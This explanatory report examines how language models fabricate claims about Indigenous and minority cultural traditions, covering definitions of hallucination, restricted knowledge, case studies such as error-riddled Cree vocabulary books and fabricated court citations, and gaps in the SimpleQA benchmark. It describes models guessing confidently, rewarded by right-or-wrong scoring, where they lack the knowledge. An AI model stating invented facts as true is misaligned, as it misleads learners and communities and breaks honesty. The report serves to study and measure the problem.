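# Measuring how often language models invent minority and Indigenous cultural traditions

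## What does it mean for a model to fabricate a cultural tradition?

A language model is a program that writes by predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). Its predictions reflect a good deal of factual knowledge, but the model does not by default look up each statement in a list of checked facts. It answers a question about the marriage customs of a people of a few thousand in the same way as a question about the boiling point of water, and the two answers tend to read equally well. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The rule usually marks each reply against a set of correct answers, called an answer key.

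A model fabricates when it states as fact a specific claim about a tradition that has no basis in that tradition. Many papers call this hallucination, a word with wider and less settled uses. In an early case from New Zealand, a reporter from the iwi (tribe) of Te Rarawa questioned ChatGPT in te reo Māori, the Māori language. *Speaking my indigenous language with new AI* (Maxwell, 2023) recounts that the reply wrongly described four neighbouring iwi of the Far North as hapū, or sub-tribes, of Te Rarawa.

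ChatGPT's reply made four autonomous peoples into branches of a fifth. This is more than a slip in labelling, though an outsider might take it for one, because iwi and hapū are units of descent, and most take their names from key ancestors. *A Brief History of Whakapapa* (Mahuika, 2019) gives the example of Kahungunu, who descend from Porourangi, the ancestor Ngāti Porou are named after, but are a separate and autonomous iwi. Bing's chatbot, which Maxwell tried for the same essay, made no apparent factual errors. Maxwell's essay covers one conversation with each product, in 2023, so it can't show how often either made errors.

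### Fabrication and its look-alikes

Researchers do not agree on a single definition of hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures an answer against the model's training data and the user's input, so an answer that agrees with the training data but is wrong about the world counts as a factual error, not a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a framework with no notion of truth, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. Such definitions mostly agree with common sense on well-documented subjects, but they can misclassify statements about a small people's traditions. If a model happened to produce an account that elders hold and nobody has written down, it would count as a hallucination, while an ethnographer's printed mistake, repeated by the model, would not.

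Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, give a definition closer to what a community needs. They call a statement a hallucination if it is made without qualifying language and a human expert able to assess it judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. They count a claim as unverified when it lacks an adequate citation. In their examples, medical diagnosis and American voting procedure, the expert can usually point to a document, but there may be nothing to cite for an oral tradition. Their definition would be close to a test for fabrication if it dropped the citation requirement and the expert were a knowledgeable member of the community.

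A community member's rejection of an answer doesn't establish that the model fabricated it, because they may reject an answer that nobody invented. Outdated information is the clearest example. In the late nineteenth century, the ethnographer Stephenson Percy Smith dated the arrival of a "Great Fleet" of Māori canoes to 1350 AD. The method behind the date averages the number of generations in several lines of descent back to the canoe crews and allows twenty-five years for each generation. Some researchers counted 20 generations, while Elsdon Best, working from Tūhoe genealogies, suggested 16.5, a difference of almost ninety years. Mahuika calls the method "fraught with problems", though the Māori scholar Apirana Ngata taught it in the 1940s. A model that gives 1350 as the date is repeating a long line of published scholarship, and newer texts could correct it.

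A stereotype is less specific than a fabrication. It applies a general picture to a whole people, and that picture often appears in many existing texts. Nineteenth-century settler writers dismissed Māori oral history as superstition and recast ancestors as characters in fairy tales. A model that presents Māori genealogy as quaint myth repeats their attitude, even if it states no false names or dates. A response can also combine both faults by adding invented details to a stock image of a "tribal ceremony".

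A model can also present a local variant as universal. Some Māori creation accounts include a supreme being named Io, and others do not. According to EBSCO's summary, Tāne separates earth and sky with a post in some accounts, and in others by standing on his head and pushing with his feet. An answer that "Māori believe" any one of these versions draws on a real tradition but wrongly attributes it to all Māori. An evaluator from a different iwi might, in good faith, mark it as invented.

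Disputed claims are the last kind that can be mistaken for fabrications. Witnesses in New Zealand's Māori Land Court recited genealogies in hearings that, as Mahuika notes, pitted Māori against each other, so the court's minute books are not a neutral record. A model that presents one party's genealogy as settled is wrong to hide the disagreement, but it did not fabricate the genealogy, which came from a person with a claim to know it. Bang and colleagues likewise don't count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contain support for it.

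Marking claims only as right or wrong groups all five faults together. To tell them apart, a marker must be able to judge where a claim might have come from as well as whether it is correct. Who can do this depends on the kind of knowledge in question.

### Who can know the answer

Fabrication is hardest to identify in descriptions of rituals. Among the Hopi of Arizona, according to Penn Museum's *Birds, Feathers, and Hopi Ceremonialism*, only the elders of the clan that "owns" a ceremony and the priests of the religious society that performs it know its full meaning, so other Hopi may be unable to say whether a description is right. The oldest written account isn't a safe standard either, because ceremonies have changed over time. Epidemics and droughts killed elders before they could pass on what they knew, parts of ceremonies disappeared, and the Hopi added new elements.

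Some cultural knowledge is restricted knowledge, which a community's own rules allow to be shared only among certain people, in certain places or on certain occasions. Outsiders are often not allowed to know it at all. The Hopi Cultural Preservation Office, which represents the tribe's cultural interests, objects that published accounts of sacred rituals have reached people for whom they were not intended, including Hopi youth and members of other clans as well as non-Hopi. Its guidance for visitors forbids photographs, sound recording, sketching and note-taking in and around the villages, and forbids publication without the office's consent.

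Communities may restrict cultural material in ways other than secrecy. Local Contexts runs a service through which communities label recorded material, and its labels show some of these restrictions. *TK Secret Sacred* covers material that was never free or public, however widely it circulates now. *TK Seasonal* marks material that people usually hear or use only at a particular time of year, and *TK Men General* marks material that usually only men of the community may use. Whether an account is proper can therefore depend on the season or the speaker.

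A made-up account of a closed ceremony is very hard to correct in public, because explaining the mistake may mean disclosing what really happens. An accurate account may be a worse breach of the community's restrictions than a false one. Who has the right to decide how a test uses restricted knowledge is a separate question from whether a model's answer is true.

Even a claim about descent can be hard to check, though a person either was or was not somebody's parent. Before print, experts taught whakapapa, Māori genealogy, in schools of learning to pupils they chose for rank and memory. Auckland Libraries' *Introduction to whakapapa research* explains that within a family, it traditionally passed by word of mouth to one member, chosen by the family as its kaitiaki, or guardian. Families later kept written books as well, but these were tapu (sacred or restricted), and NRAIT's *Whakapapa*,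 a page by a Māori trust, notes that families often buried them with their owners.

Several recitations of the same line of descent can all be correct. Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, lists the accepted forms: taotahi leaves out husbands and wives, whakamoe includes them, and tātai hikohiko skips generations to bring out the most important ancestors. In Te Ara's video *Explaining whakapapa* (2013), the elder Tom Roa explains his descent from Maniapoto, the founding ancestor of his tribe. Te Ara's *Maniapoto's whakapapa in graphic form*, based on information from Tūhuatahi Tui Adams, goes many generations further back. An answer key built from either account would penalise a model for matching the other, but a name that appears in no recitation is still an invention.

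Some whakapapa is public, but the right people have not necessarily checked it. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai (2026), in *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data*, describe it as highly sensitive information now scattered across archives, social media and commercial genealogy sites, often without proper validation. They held two meetings in late 2024 with 23 members of Ngāti Tiipa, a hapū of the Waikato region. When the group read a digitised coroner's inquiry from the mid-twentieth century, one participant recognised from the surnames and ages that the people in it were siblings, and a younger participant then connected them to an elder in the room. A stranger would have seen the names but not the ties to living people. So even where a document exists, the person able to check a claim against it may be a relative.

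Written and oral evidence about historical events usually overlap. The date of the Battle of the Little Bighorn, where Lakota and Cheyenne fighters defeated George Armstrong Custer in 1876, has one right answer. What individual people did there is less certain, and American Heritage's *Last Ghastly Moments at the Little Bighorn* points out that some of the battle's events survived only in the oral traditions of the tribes that fought. The Northern Cheyenne did not make their account of Custer's death public until 2005 because the chiefs had imposed a silence of a hundred summers, according to the elder Frank Rowland, quoted in Mental Floss' *Retrobituaries*. An answer key compiled from print in 2004 would have left that account out, and a marker could easily have taken it for invention. Retellings of the account also differ. Buffalo Calf Road Woman kills Custer in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's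 *Buffalo Calf Road Woman delivered Custer’s fatal blow*, but in the Mental Floss version she knocks him off his horse and may have killed him.

In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada considered how much weight courts should give oral histories. Hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en had claimed land based partly on these histories. Each Gitksan House has its own adaawk, a body of sacred tradition about its ancestors and territories, and the people retell their histories in front of one another in the feast hall. The trial judge had excluded the oral histories or given them no independent weight. The Supreme Court held that the resulting findings could not stand and ordered a new trial. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Delgamuukw Case* summarises the principle that courts must treat oral history as equal to other types of evidence. This rule concerns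 proof in land claims and does not settle which of two oral accounts is true. But it is a reason not to treat a claim's absence from the written record as a sign that it is false, which is an easy mistake in fact-checking.

### Why models guess

Thin documentation explains much of the problem, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the explanation a mathematical form. During pretraining, a model sees fluent text with no labels marking statements as true or false. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text or appears too rarely, the model can't infer it from patterns, even though it has learned what a birthday looks like.

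Their central quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Statisticians use the same share to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed altogether. For facts with no learnable pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with probability of at least 99 per cent

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, E the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N the number of training examples, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the data, which pretraining tends to keep small. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The third term matters for small N: it takes off roughly 12 percentage points at a million examples and half a point at a billion.

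Like a birthday, the identity of a particular person's grandmother can't be inferred from general patterns. Knowing many Māori names and how descent lines usually run is enough to compose a believable answer, but not to determine the correct one. Still, the theorem gives an average over everything the model trained on, under the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors. It gives no separate figure for Te Rarawa or the Hopi, and real traditions have more internal pattern than birthdays do.

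A model with a little knowledge of a subject can be more likely to fabricate than a model with none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives a Māori example: a small model with no knowledge of Māori can reply that it does not know, whereas a model with some knowledge has to work out how confident to be. Two answers in *Māori culture and language observations with ChatGPT*, an early test by the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru, fit this argument, though two answers prove little. A question about Tahupotiki, founding ancestor of the Ngāi Tahu iwi, produced an abstention, which is a reply in which the model states that it does not know or declines to answer. A question about Tā Tipene O'Regan, a living Ngāi Tahu leader with a large public record, produced a fluent biography that changed his title from Tā (Sir) to Dame.

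Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers compete on reward guessing instead. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, though its rubric (its written scoring criteria) may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a passable reply containing hallucinations. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Letting the model search the web reduces errors, but guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing, as will often happen with restricted or unwritten knowledge.

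### Making a wrong answer cost something

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty, stated openly in the test's instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect, from answering,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Below the threshold, abstaining is the better choice.

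Suppose the question is the name of a hapū's founding ancestor and the model's best candidate has a 0.3 chance of being right. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and guessing is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points. Under plain right-or-wrong marking the same guess is worth +0.3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would make guessing pay from a confidence of two-thirds.)

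| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong marking | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short general-knowledge questions with no particular focus on Indigenous peoples. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with 3 points deducted for each wrong answer, it scores −201 per hundred questions against −56 for the newer model. Both would have scored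 higher, at zero, by abstaining on every question. The comparison is a little unfair because neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty.

The same figures show why a fabrication rate, the share of questions a model answers with a fabrication, is hard to interpret without knowing whether abstentions are counted. SimpleQA counts wrong answers of every kind, but the same arithmetic applies to fabrications. The newer model abstained far more often than o4-mini. Its error rate is 26 per cent with abstentions in the denominator. Without them, it is 26 out of 48, or 54 per cent, against 76 per cent for o4-mini.

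Someone also has to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but they use stated, somewhat arbitrary thresholds because harm varies with the problem and the user. At t = 0.9, one wrong ancestor cancels the credit for nine correct ones. A family guardian might think that is about right for whakapapa but needlessly strict for the date of a battle.

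## What harm has been documented?

The best-documented harm concerns vocabulary. A language book pairs words with meanings, and a fluent speaker can check each pair without disclosing anything restricted. Claims about ceremonies and lines of descent are much harder to check in public, and the evidence about them is thinner.

### Language books by untraceable authors

Amazon has sold a series of books that claim to teach the most common words of Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot and other languages. They have near-identical covers and cost between 45 and 65 Canadian dollars. The Plains Cree volumes are credited to Thomas Bear, whose biography describes him as a distinguished expert who gives workshops and seminars. According to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, reporters could find no digital record of a Plains Cree instructor by that name, and a search for the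 book's ISBN (the number that identifies a published title) returned nothing.

The reporters showed sample text from Bear's book of adjectives to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from the Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation. He sensed a problem within seconds, and most of the words turned out to be mistranslated or made up. The book gives "all" as the meaning of *nikan*, which Lewis translates as "in the front". He did not recognise *âkayâs* or *kostaw* at all. The book's subject is itself something of a mistake because, as Lewis explained, adjectives don't fully exist in Cree, where one long verb can express what takes a sentence in English. He had also never heard of Bear, which is significant because Plains Cree instructors are a small group. However, Lewis gave a quick expert opinion on a sample and did not count errors.

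The Ojibwe volumes appeared under the name Noah Whitecloud. Becking's *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* reports that Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic bought one. She coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, the language that includes Ojibwe, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, and she collects books about it. She thought the layout looked good but found the verbs "riddled with inaccurate translations". When she asked around, she learned that her son, who teaches the language, and a friend of his had already seen the book. Becking says similar books have been sold for other languages, including Inuktitut and Yurok.

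McLeod-Shabogesic fears that beginners may study such a book in good faith, feel hurt and discouraged when they try to use what they learned, and then have to unlearn it. She also thinks the books compromise the long-term integrity of languages that residential and day schools had already brought close to extinction. Lewis similarly worries about well-intentioned beginners. Both know such learners, and the harm to them is plausible, but it is a prediction, and neither describes a particular learner whom a book misled. The three reviews that APTN's reporters found under the Plains Cree adjectives book all came from people who weren't fooled by it. This is weak evidence that no one was misled, since a beginner who believed the book would have no reason to complain.

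### Counting the errors

The only count comes from Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta. In *AI*, a technical report marked as work in progress, he compared the eight verbs that the Plains Cree series ranks as most frequent, and seven of its top nouns, with the actual Cree words and their meanings.

| List | Entries checked | Entirely wrong | Near the right meaning | Right or largely right |
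|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Nouns | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Many of the wrong entries attach a real Cree word to an unrelated meaning. The book gives *amisk* ("beaver") for "time", *êkwa* ("and") for "thing", and *mîcisow* ("he or she eats") for "get". Other entries are garbled. The book's word for "know", *kiteyimiht*, may be a corruption of *kiskêyihtam*, "he or she knows it". Some entries are near misses. The book uses *nêhiyawak*, "Cree people", for "people" in general, and translates a verb for running as "come".

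Counting only the entries that are entirely wrong, the fabrication rate is 8 out of 15, or 53 per cent. The denominator is every entry checked, because a printed word list contains no abstentions. With so few entries, the true rate across the lists could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27 and 79 per cent, even if Arppe had drawn them at random. He instead took them from the top of each list, which holds the most common words. Those words are the most likely to have appeared in a language model's training data, so the rest of the entries could well be worse. Arppe glanced at other pages and saw the same patterns, but he did not score them. He also marked the entries alone, and suggested that a colleague might verify his analysis.

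The example sentences contain errors that a count of meanings does not capture. One, *Niya aya nâpêw*, is supposed to mean "I have a man". It uses a separate pronoun for "I", as English does, whereas Cree would mark the person on the verb, giving the single word *nitayâwâw*. A learner who memorised the sentence would pick up English grammar with Cree-looking words. Some of the English is faulty too, such as the sentence illustrating "life", which repeats "if you embrace it" three times.

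### Did a language model write them?

Arppe at first feared that somebody had scraped his laboratory's Cree dictionary and text collection, but he concluded that this had apparently not happened, at least not directly. He then asked the free version of ChatGPT, without logging in, for the ten most common Cree verbs with definitions and example sentences. It returned a tidy list of mostly "Cree-seeming gibberish" with an occasional correct item. When he asked for common verbs again, some definitions changed. For example, *pākwāhk* was "to run" in one list and "to play" in the other. ChatGPT also gave him ten Cree adjectives, including *mīcisow*, which it had earlier correctly translated as "to eat" and now translated as "good".

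The books and the ChatGPT lists have the same kind of fault, but they don't match in detail. Of the eight verbs Arppe copied from the book, only *mîcisow* is also among ChatGPT's first ten, with a different meaning. His experiment shows that someone could have used a free chatbot to produce such a book with very little effort, but it can't show that anyone did.

APTN's reporters ran the introduction to Bear's adjectives book through three AI detectors, and all three rated it 100 per cent AI-generated. The reporters caution that detectors make mistakes, and they did not test the word lists. David Gerhard, who heads computer science at the University of Manitoba, pointed to the made-up ISBN and the fake author profile. Those are good evidence of fraud, but not necessarily of AI, since people invented authors long before language models existed. McLeod-Shabogesic is certain that AI generated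 the Ojibwe book, though Becking reports no test. AI authorship is the most likely explanation for the whole series, but it is still an inference, whereas speakers and a linguist have directly shown that the translations are wrong.

No seller has answered the accusations. The reporters could not contact "Bear" without buying the book, and Amazon would not confirm who was selling it. Amazon spokesperson Tim Gillman said the company has guidelines for all books, "whether AI-generated or not", and removes titles that break them. After the reporters contacted Amazon, it took down the Plains Cree adjectives book and several other titles, but a handful of similar ones stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series became unavailable after an outcry on social media, then returned under new listings.

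Gillman did not say which guideline the removed book had broken. Amazon's self-publishing rules require authors to disclose AI-generated text, but not text they wrote themselves and improved with an AI tool. Disclosure can show how a book was written, but it does not help a learner who needs to know whether *amisk* means "beaver", and Amazon would need someone who reads Cree to enforce that kind of accuracy.

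*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026) lists false vocabulary books among the harms of AI, and argues that false information can do disproportionate damage where few fluent speakers remain to correct it. A researcher at Canada's National Research Council wrote it in June 2026 with two organisations that support language revival, the First Peoples' Cultural Council in British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project. It cites APTN's report for the books, so it adds the judgement of experienced practitioners but no new case.

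Garbled emergency information that US federal agencies sent out in Alaska Native languages has also been cited as an example, described as "believed to be AI-translated". The news report cited for it dates from January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's public release, and concerns relief after an earlier typhoon. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to have produced the text, although an older translation program may have. The garbled text failed people applying for disaster relief, but it is a poor example of what language models do.

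### Wikipedia editions with almost no editors

Volunteers write and check Wikipedia's editions in hundreds of languages, which works badly when an edition has hardly any volunteers. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, yet only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its edition over two decades. A member of Wikipedia's Language Committee gave these figures in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, when accepting a proposal to shut the edition down.

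The committee member described most of the articles as short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, from AI tools such as Google Translate, and it was often nonsense that "could misrepresent the language". The quoted phrase describes a possible effect. The decision rests on the judgement of people who looked at the edition, not on a published count of machine-written pages. Machine text was only part of the problem, since the edition had never had a working community and had hardly grown in five years. More Greenlandic-speaking editors could have deleted the nonsense as it arrived.

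A dispute elsewhere on Wikipedia gives an idea of what such editors do. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit organisation, pays translators a monthly stipend to translate articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that volunteers found false material in the translations. A draft about the French noble family La Bourdonnaye cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but the editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page and found nothing about the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained whole paragraphs from unrelated sources.

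Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad cases, and found errors among them, but gave no error rate. The volunteers then agreed to block any of the association's translators who gets four warnings in six months for unverifiable content and then offends again. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, accepted that "errors absolutely do occur" and blamed a few translators who had worked too fast. He said translators must check their text against the cited sources, and that a second language model will now compare each draft with the original, in addition to human review.

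This case shows that machine translation can add fabricated claims to an article as well as mangle its grammar, though it did not happen in a small-language edition. The only way to notice the fabrications here was to open the cited book, which a volunteer was willing to do for an article on a French noble family. An article on a Greenlandic family might have no book to check and no volunteer willing to check it.

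### Does the bad text return as training data?

Many people worry that language models will keep adding to the errors in small languages. Someone publishes machine-made text in a small language, a crawler collects it, and a model trained on it learns the mistakes. People then use that model to write more pages, which the next crawler collects. The bad text may be a large part of everything written in a language with a few thousand genuine pages, whereas it would be diluted in a language with billions.

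The loop would also change the kind of error models make. The theorem about guessing in the previous section assumed error-free training text. If a false translation appears on fifty pages, a model may learn it as firmly as a true one and be no more likely to abstain. Repeating that translation would not count as a hallucination under the definition in *HalluLens*, though a Cree speaker would still reject it.

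Researchers have measured one part of this loop for Yiddish. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used collection of web text in 101 languages. They looked for web addresses suggesting that a page was one of many automatic translations of the same site, ran a second language-identification program over the whole collection, and checked hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand. Of about 144,000 pages labelled as Yiddish, 42.2 per cent came from sources known to be genuine, at least 29.8 per cent appeared to be machine-translated, and 21.9 per cent were in Hebrew. The rest were fragments, multilingual pages and small uncatalogued sources. If the Hebrew pages and this remainder are excluded, about two in five pages appeared to be machine-translated.

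This is a proper count, and it shows that the problem is older than chatbots. mC4 dates from 2021 at the latest, so its translations must come from earlier programs. But Yiddish has around a million speakers and a large printed literature, which puts it in a far better position than Greenlandic or Plains Cree. The researchers also classified pages by how they were made, not by whether their contents were true. A machine-translated hotel advertisement, for example, can be in bad Yiddish without containing invented claims about Jewish tradition.

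There is some indirect evidence that bad text makes a model worse. Katz and colleagues assembled a cleaner collection of 915 million Yiddish words, mostly from digitised books, and used it to train an existing model further. The resulting model outperformed open models of similar size and wrote more natural Yiddish, with less German influence. This would be expected if junk text had been holding the other models back. However, the new collection is also about three times as large as the Yiddish part of mC4, and the extra training concentrated heavily on Yiddish, so the improvement could come from more Yiddish text, cleaner text or both.

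Wikipedia's part in the loop is even less certain. Katz and colleagues treat the Yiddish edition as a good source and include it in their clean collection, so a small edition is not necessarily bad. It supplies only 0.3 per cent of the collection's words, because Yiddish has so many books. A language with no digitised library would presumably depend much more on its Wikipedia, so a bad edition would do more harm. This is why the Greenlandic case worries people.

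Researchers have therefore measured only one step of the loop well, and the rest is inferred. To test the rest, they would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-made pages and one without, and compare how often each fabricates. They would then have to count machine-made pages again in a later crawl and trace some of the new ones to models trained on the old ones. For a language with only a few thousand web pages, the first experiment should be affordable. Tracing would be much harder, because text rarely carries a reliable mark of the program that produced it.

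### Ceremonies, ancestors and history

The clearest case involving descent comes from an Australian court. Aboriginal groups can claim native title, meaning rights in land under their own traditional law, and they usually support the claim with evidence about their ancestors and history. In January 2025, lawyers for the Wamba Wemba claim group in Victoria filed a summary of who the group were and how they made decisions, with numerous footnotes to anthropological and historical reports. First Nations Legal & Research Services, which had to produce the cited documents, searched its own database and then public ones. It concluded that most of the documents did not exist and that others were wrongly cited.

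The judge in *Murray v State of Victoria*, Murphy (2025), recorded that a junior solicitor, working away from the office where the genuine reports were kept, had searched Google Scholar and used the first result for each footnote. When she later tried to repeat the searches, she got different results and could not explain why. Murphy thought it likely that generative AI had produced the false citations, "possibly associated with Google Scholar", so the role of AI is an inference here too.

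Murphy identified the harm as cost, inconvenience and delay, and ordered the law firm to pay the other parties' resulting costs itself. He did not refer the lawyers to their regulator because they had apologised and dealt with the problem promptly. Nothing in his reasons suggests that the group's account of its ancestors was false. The fabrication was in the evidence offered for that account, which is serious in a field where claimants have had to fight for courts to give weight to their histories. This is the best documented case here because the researchers searched for every cited document and the solicitors gave sworn evidence.

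Most other reports involve social media, where the evidence is weaker. In *The AI enshittification of local history* (2026), a teacher of local history in the north-western United States investigates a Facebook post from an account called American Indian Heroes. The text, which the teacher judged to be AI-generated, mixed historical myths with sentimental moralising about Native people. The post's photograph showed a Native family in front of a sweeping view. An image search found what seems to be the original, captioned "Spokane group - 1899", in which the family sits in a yard with a white picket fence. Other copies on Facebook labelled the same people as Flathead or Apache. A descendant had named some of them under one copy.

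So somebody had altered a picture of identifiable people, and others had assigned them to peoples they may not have belonged to. People, rather than a model, may well have added the wrong tribal labels. A relative could correct this, as with the coroner's inquiry that members of Ngāti Tiipa read together, but only if the relative happened to see the post. The teacher counted 179 shares at the time of writing and guessed that there could be thousands within a week. The teacher also reports that students researching local topics increasingly bring back material of this kind. This is first-hand testimony about harm to learners, but it includes no numbers.

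In other cases, the speaker is invented. The New Daily's *This TikTok star sharing Australian animal stories doesn’t exist* (2026) describes the "Bush Legend", an AI-generated Aboriginal man, sometimes painted in ochre, who presents facts about native animals to didgeridoo music. Some viewers commented that he should have his own television show. In September, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026), a news website was using three AI journalists, one of them posing as an Inuk reporter covering Nunavut. Like Thomas Bear, these characters claim the authority of a community member. Their statements may still be true, so a test that checks only those statements could miss the invented identity.

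Native technology experts worry that AI-generated images and videos with a vaguely Native look are undoing decades of work against film stereotypes, a concern discussed in the Native America Calling broadcast *The growing AI appropriation threat* (2026). Pine and colleagues report in their June statement that communities fear the imitation of members' voices without consent, especially the voices of people who have died. They give no examples, so for now this is a predicted harm.

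The evidence is weakest for ritual. The Wild Hunt's *Study Reports AI-Generated Books Flood Witchcraft and Religious Publishing* (2026) describes a study that judged many religious books likely to be AI-generated, with books on witchcraft among the worst affected. Pagan authors' and leaders' concerns include accuracy and spiritual practice. But an AI-generated book can still describe a rite correctly, so even a reliable count of such books would not give a fabrication rate. Modern Pagans also publish a great deal about their practices, unlike the Hopi religious societies, whose members could hardly correct a false account in print.

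Taiuru asked ChatGPT to "create a karakia to Tangaroa", a prayer or incantation to the being many iwi associate with the ocean, and it composed one in Māori. This was not a fabrication, because he had asked for something new. It would become one if somebody copied it into a lesson or a website as a traditional karakia, and readers could not tell from the text alone that it wasn't. Taiuru ran the test partly because he wondered whether students in Māori-immersion schools would use ChatGPT for their essays. Invented material could also reach classrooms through teachers. *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (The Point, 2025) describes an Australian trial in which two chatbots invented or recommended unsuitable resources for a physics lesson.

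## Why do standard fact tests miss this kind of invention?

Developers already test their models for false statements, and some of these tests are large and careful. Most contain hardly any questions about small peoples, but adding questions could fix that. The harder problem is that the usual rules for writing and marking questions exclude many facts that a small people would consider basic. SimpleQA, the OpenAI benchmark behind the o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores above, is a good example because OpenAI has published both the rules and the questions.

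### How a question gets into SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's annotators wrote the 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and the writer had to link to a web page supporting it. The writer then read four answers from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer. OpenAI discarded the question if the two disagreed, or if their sources did not come from at least two different websites. One question that met these conditions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

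The questions are open-ended, so the model answers in its own words rather than picking from a list. A second language model, the automated judge, compares each reply with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted, which includes replies that decline to answer.

These conditions suit questions about awards and album releases, but many good questions about a small people's traditions would fail them. The question of how Tāne separated earth and sky has at least two right answers. A question about a line of descent that appears only on an iwi's own website would fail the two-website rule. Even if an elder wrote the question, OpenAI would reject it unless a second annotator reached the same answer.

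OpenAI's quality check also treats disagreement as a fault. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and Wei and colleagues used the mismatches to estimate that about 3 per cent of the benchmark is faulty. The most common faults were ambiguous wording, reputable sources that contradict each other, and questions with more than one correct answer. These are defects in a test about television and sport, but they would not be in a test about the accounts of Tāne.

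### What the audit counted

*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited all 4,326 questions for cultural narrowness. Its rubric has six parts, each scored from 0 to 2, with higher scores for narrower questions. An automated procedure scored the whole benchmark, and two people separately scored 52 questions.

| Part of the rubric | SimpleQA average (0–2) | Agreement between the two people |
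|---|---|---|
| Western point of reference | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Dependence on English-language sources | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Demand for a single truth | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Focus on individuals rather than groups | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Global South absent or seen through a colonial lens | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Oral or community knowledge excluded | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The audit's counts are more useful than these scores. Encyclopedias such as Wikipedia and Britannica are the main source for 72.8 per cent of the questions, and for 82.9 per cent of those that ask for a date. Community or social sources are the main source for fewer than one question in a thousand. Zahra and colleagues found 362 questions, 8.4 per cent of the total, that refer to the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and most of Asia). But 128 of the 362 concern Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality there was founded. All other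 Global South subjects account for 234 questions, or 5.41 per cent of all questions.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google found nearly the same figure for Colombia, counting 119 founding-date questions while preparing *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Both teams think one annotator wrote them. Haas and colleagues note that OpenAI did not publish annotators' identities, so this is a plausible inference from how alike the questions are.

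The 234 questions cover so much of the world that most small peoples probably have none about them. A model could invent everything it writes about the Hopi or Te Rarawa without lowering its score on a benchmark that has no questions about them.

### Which history a founding date records

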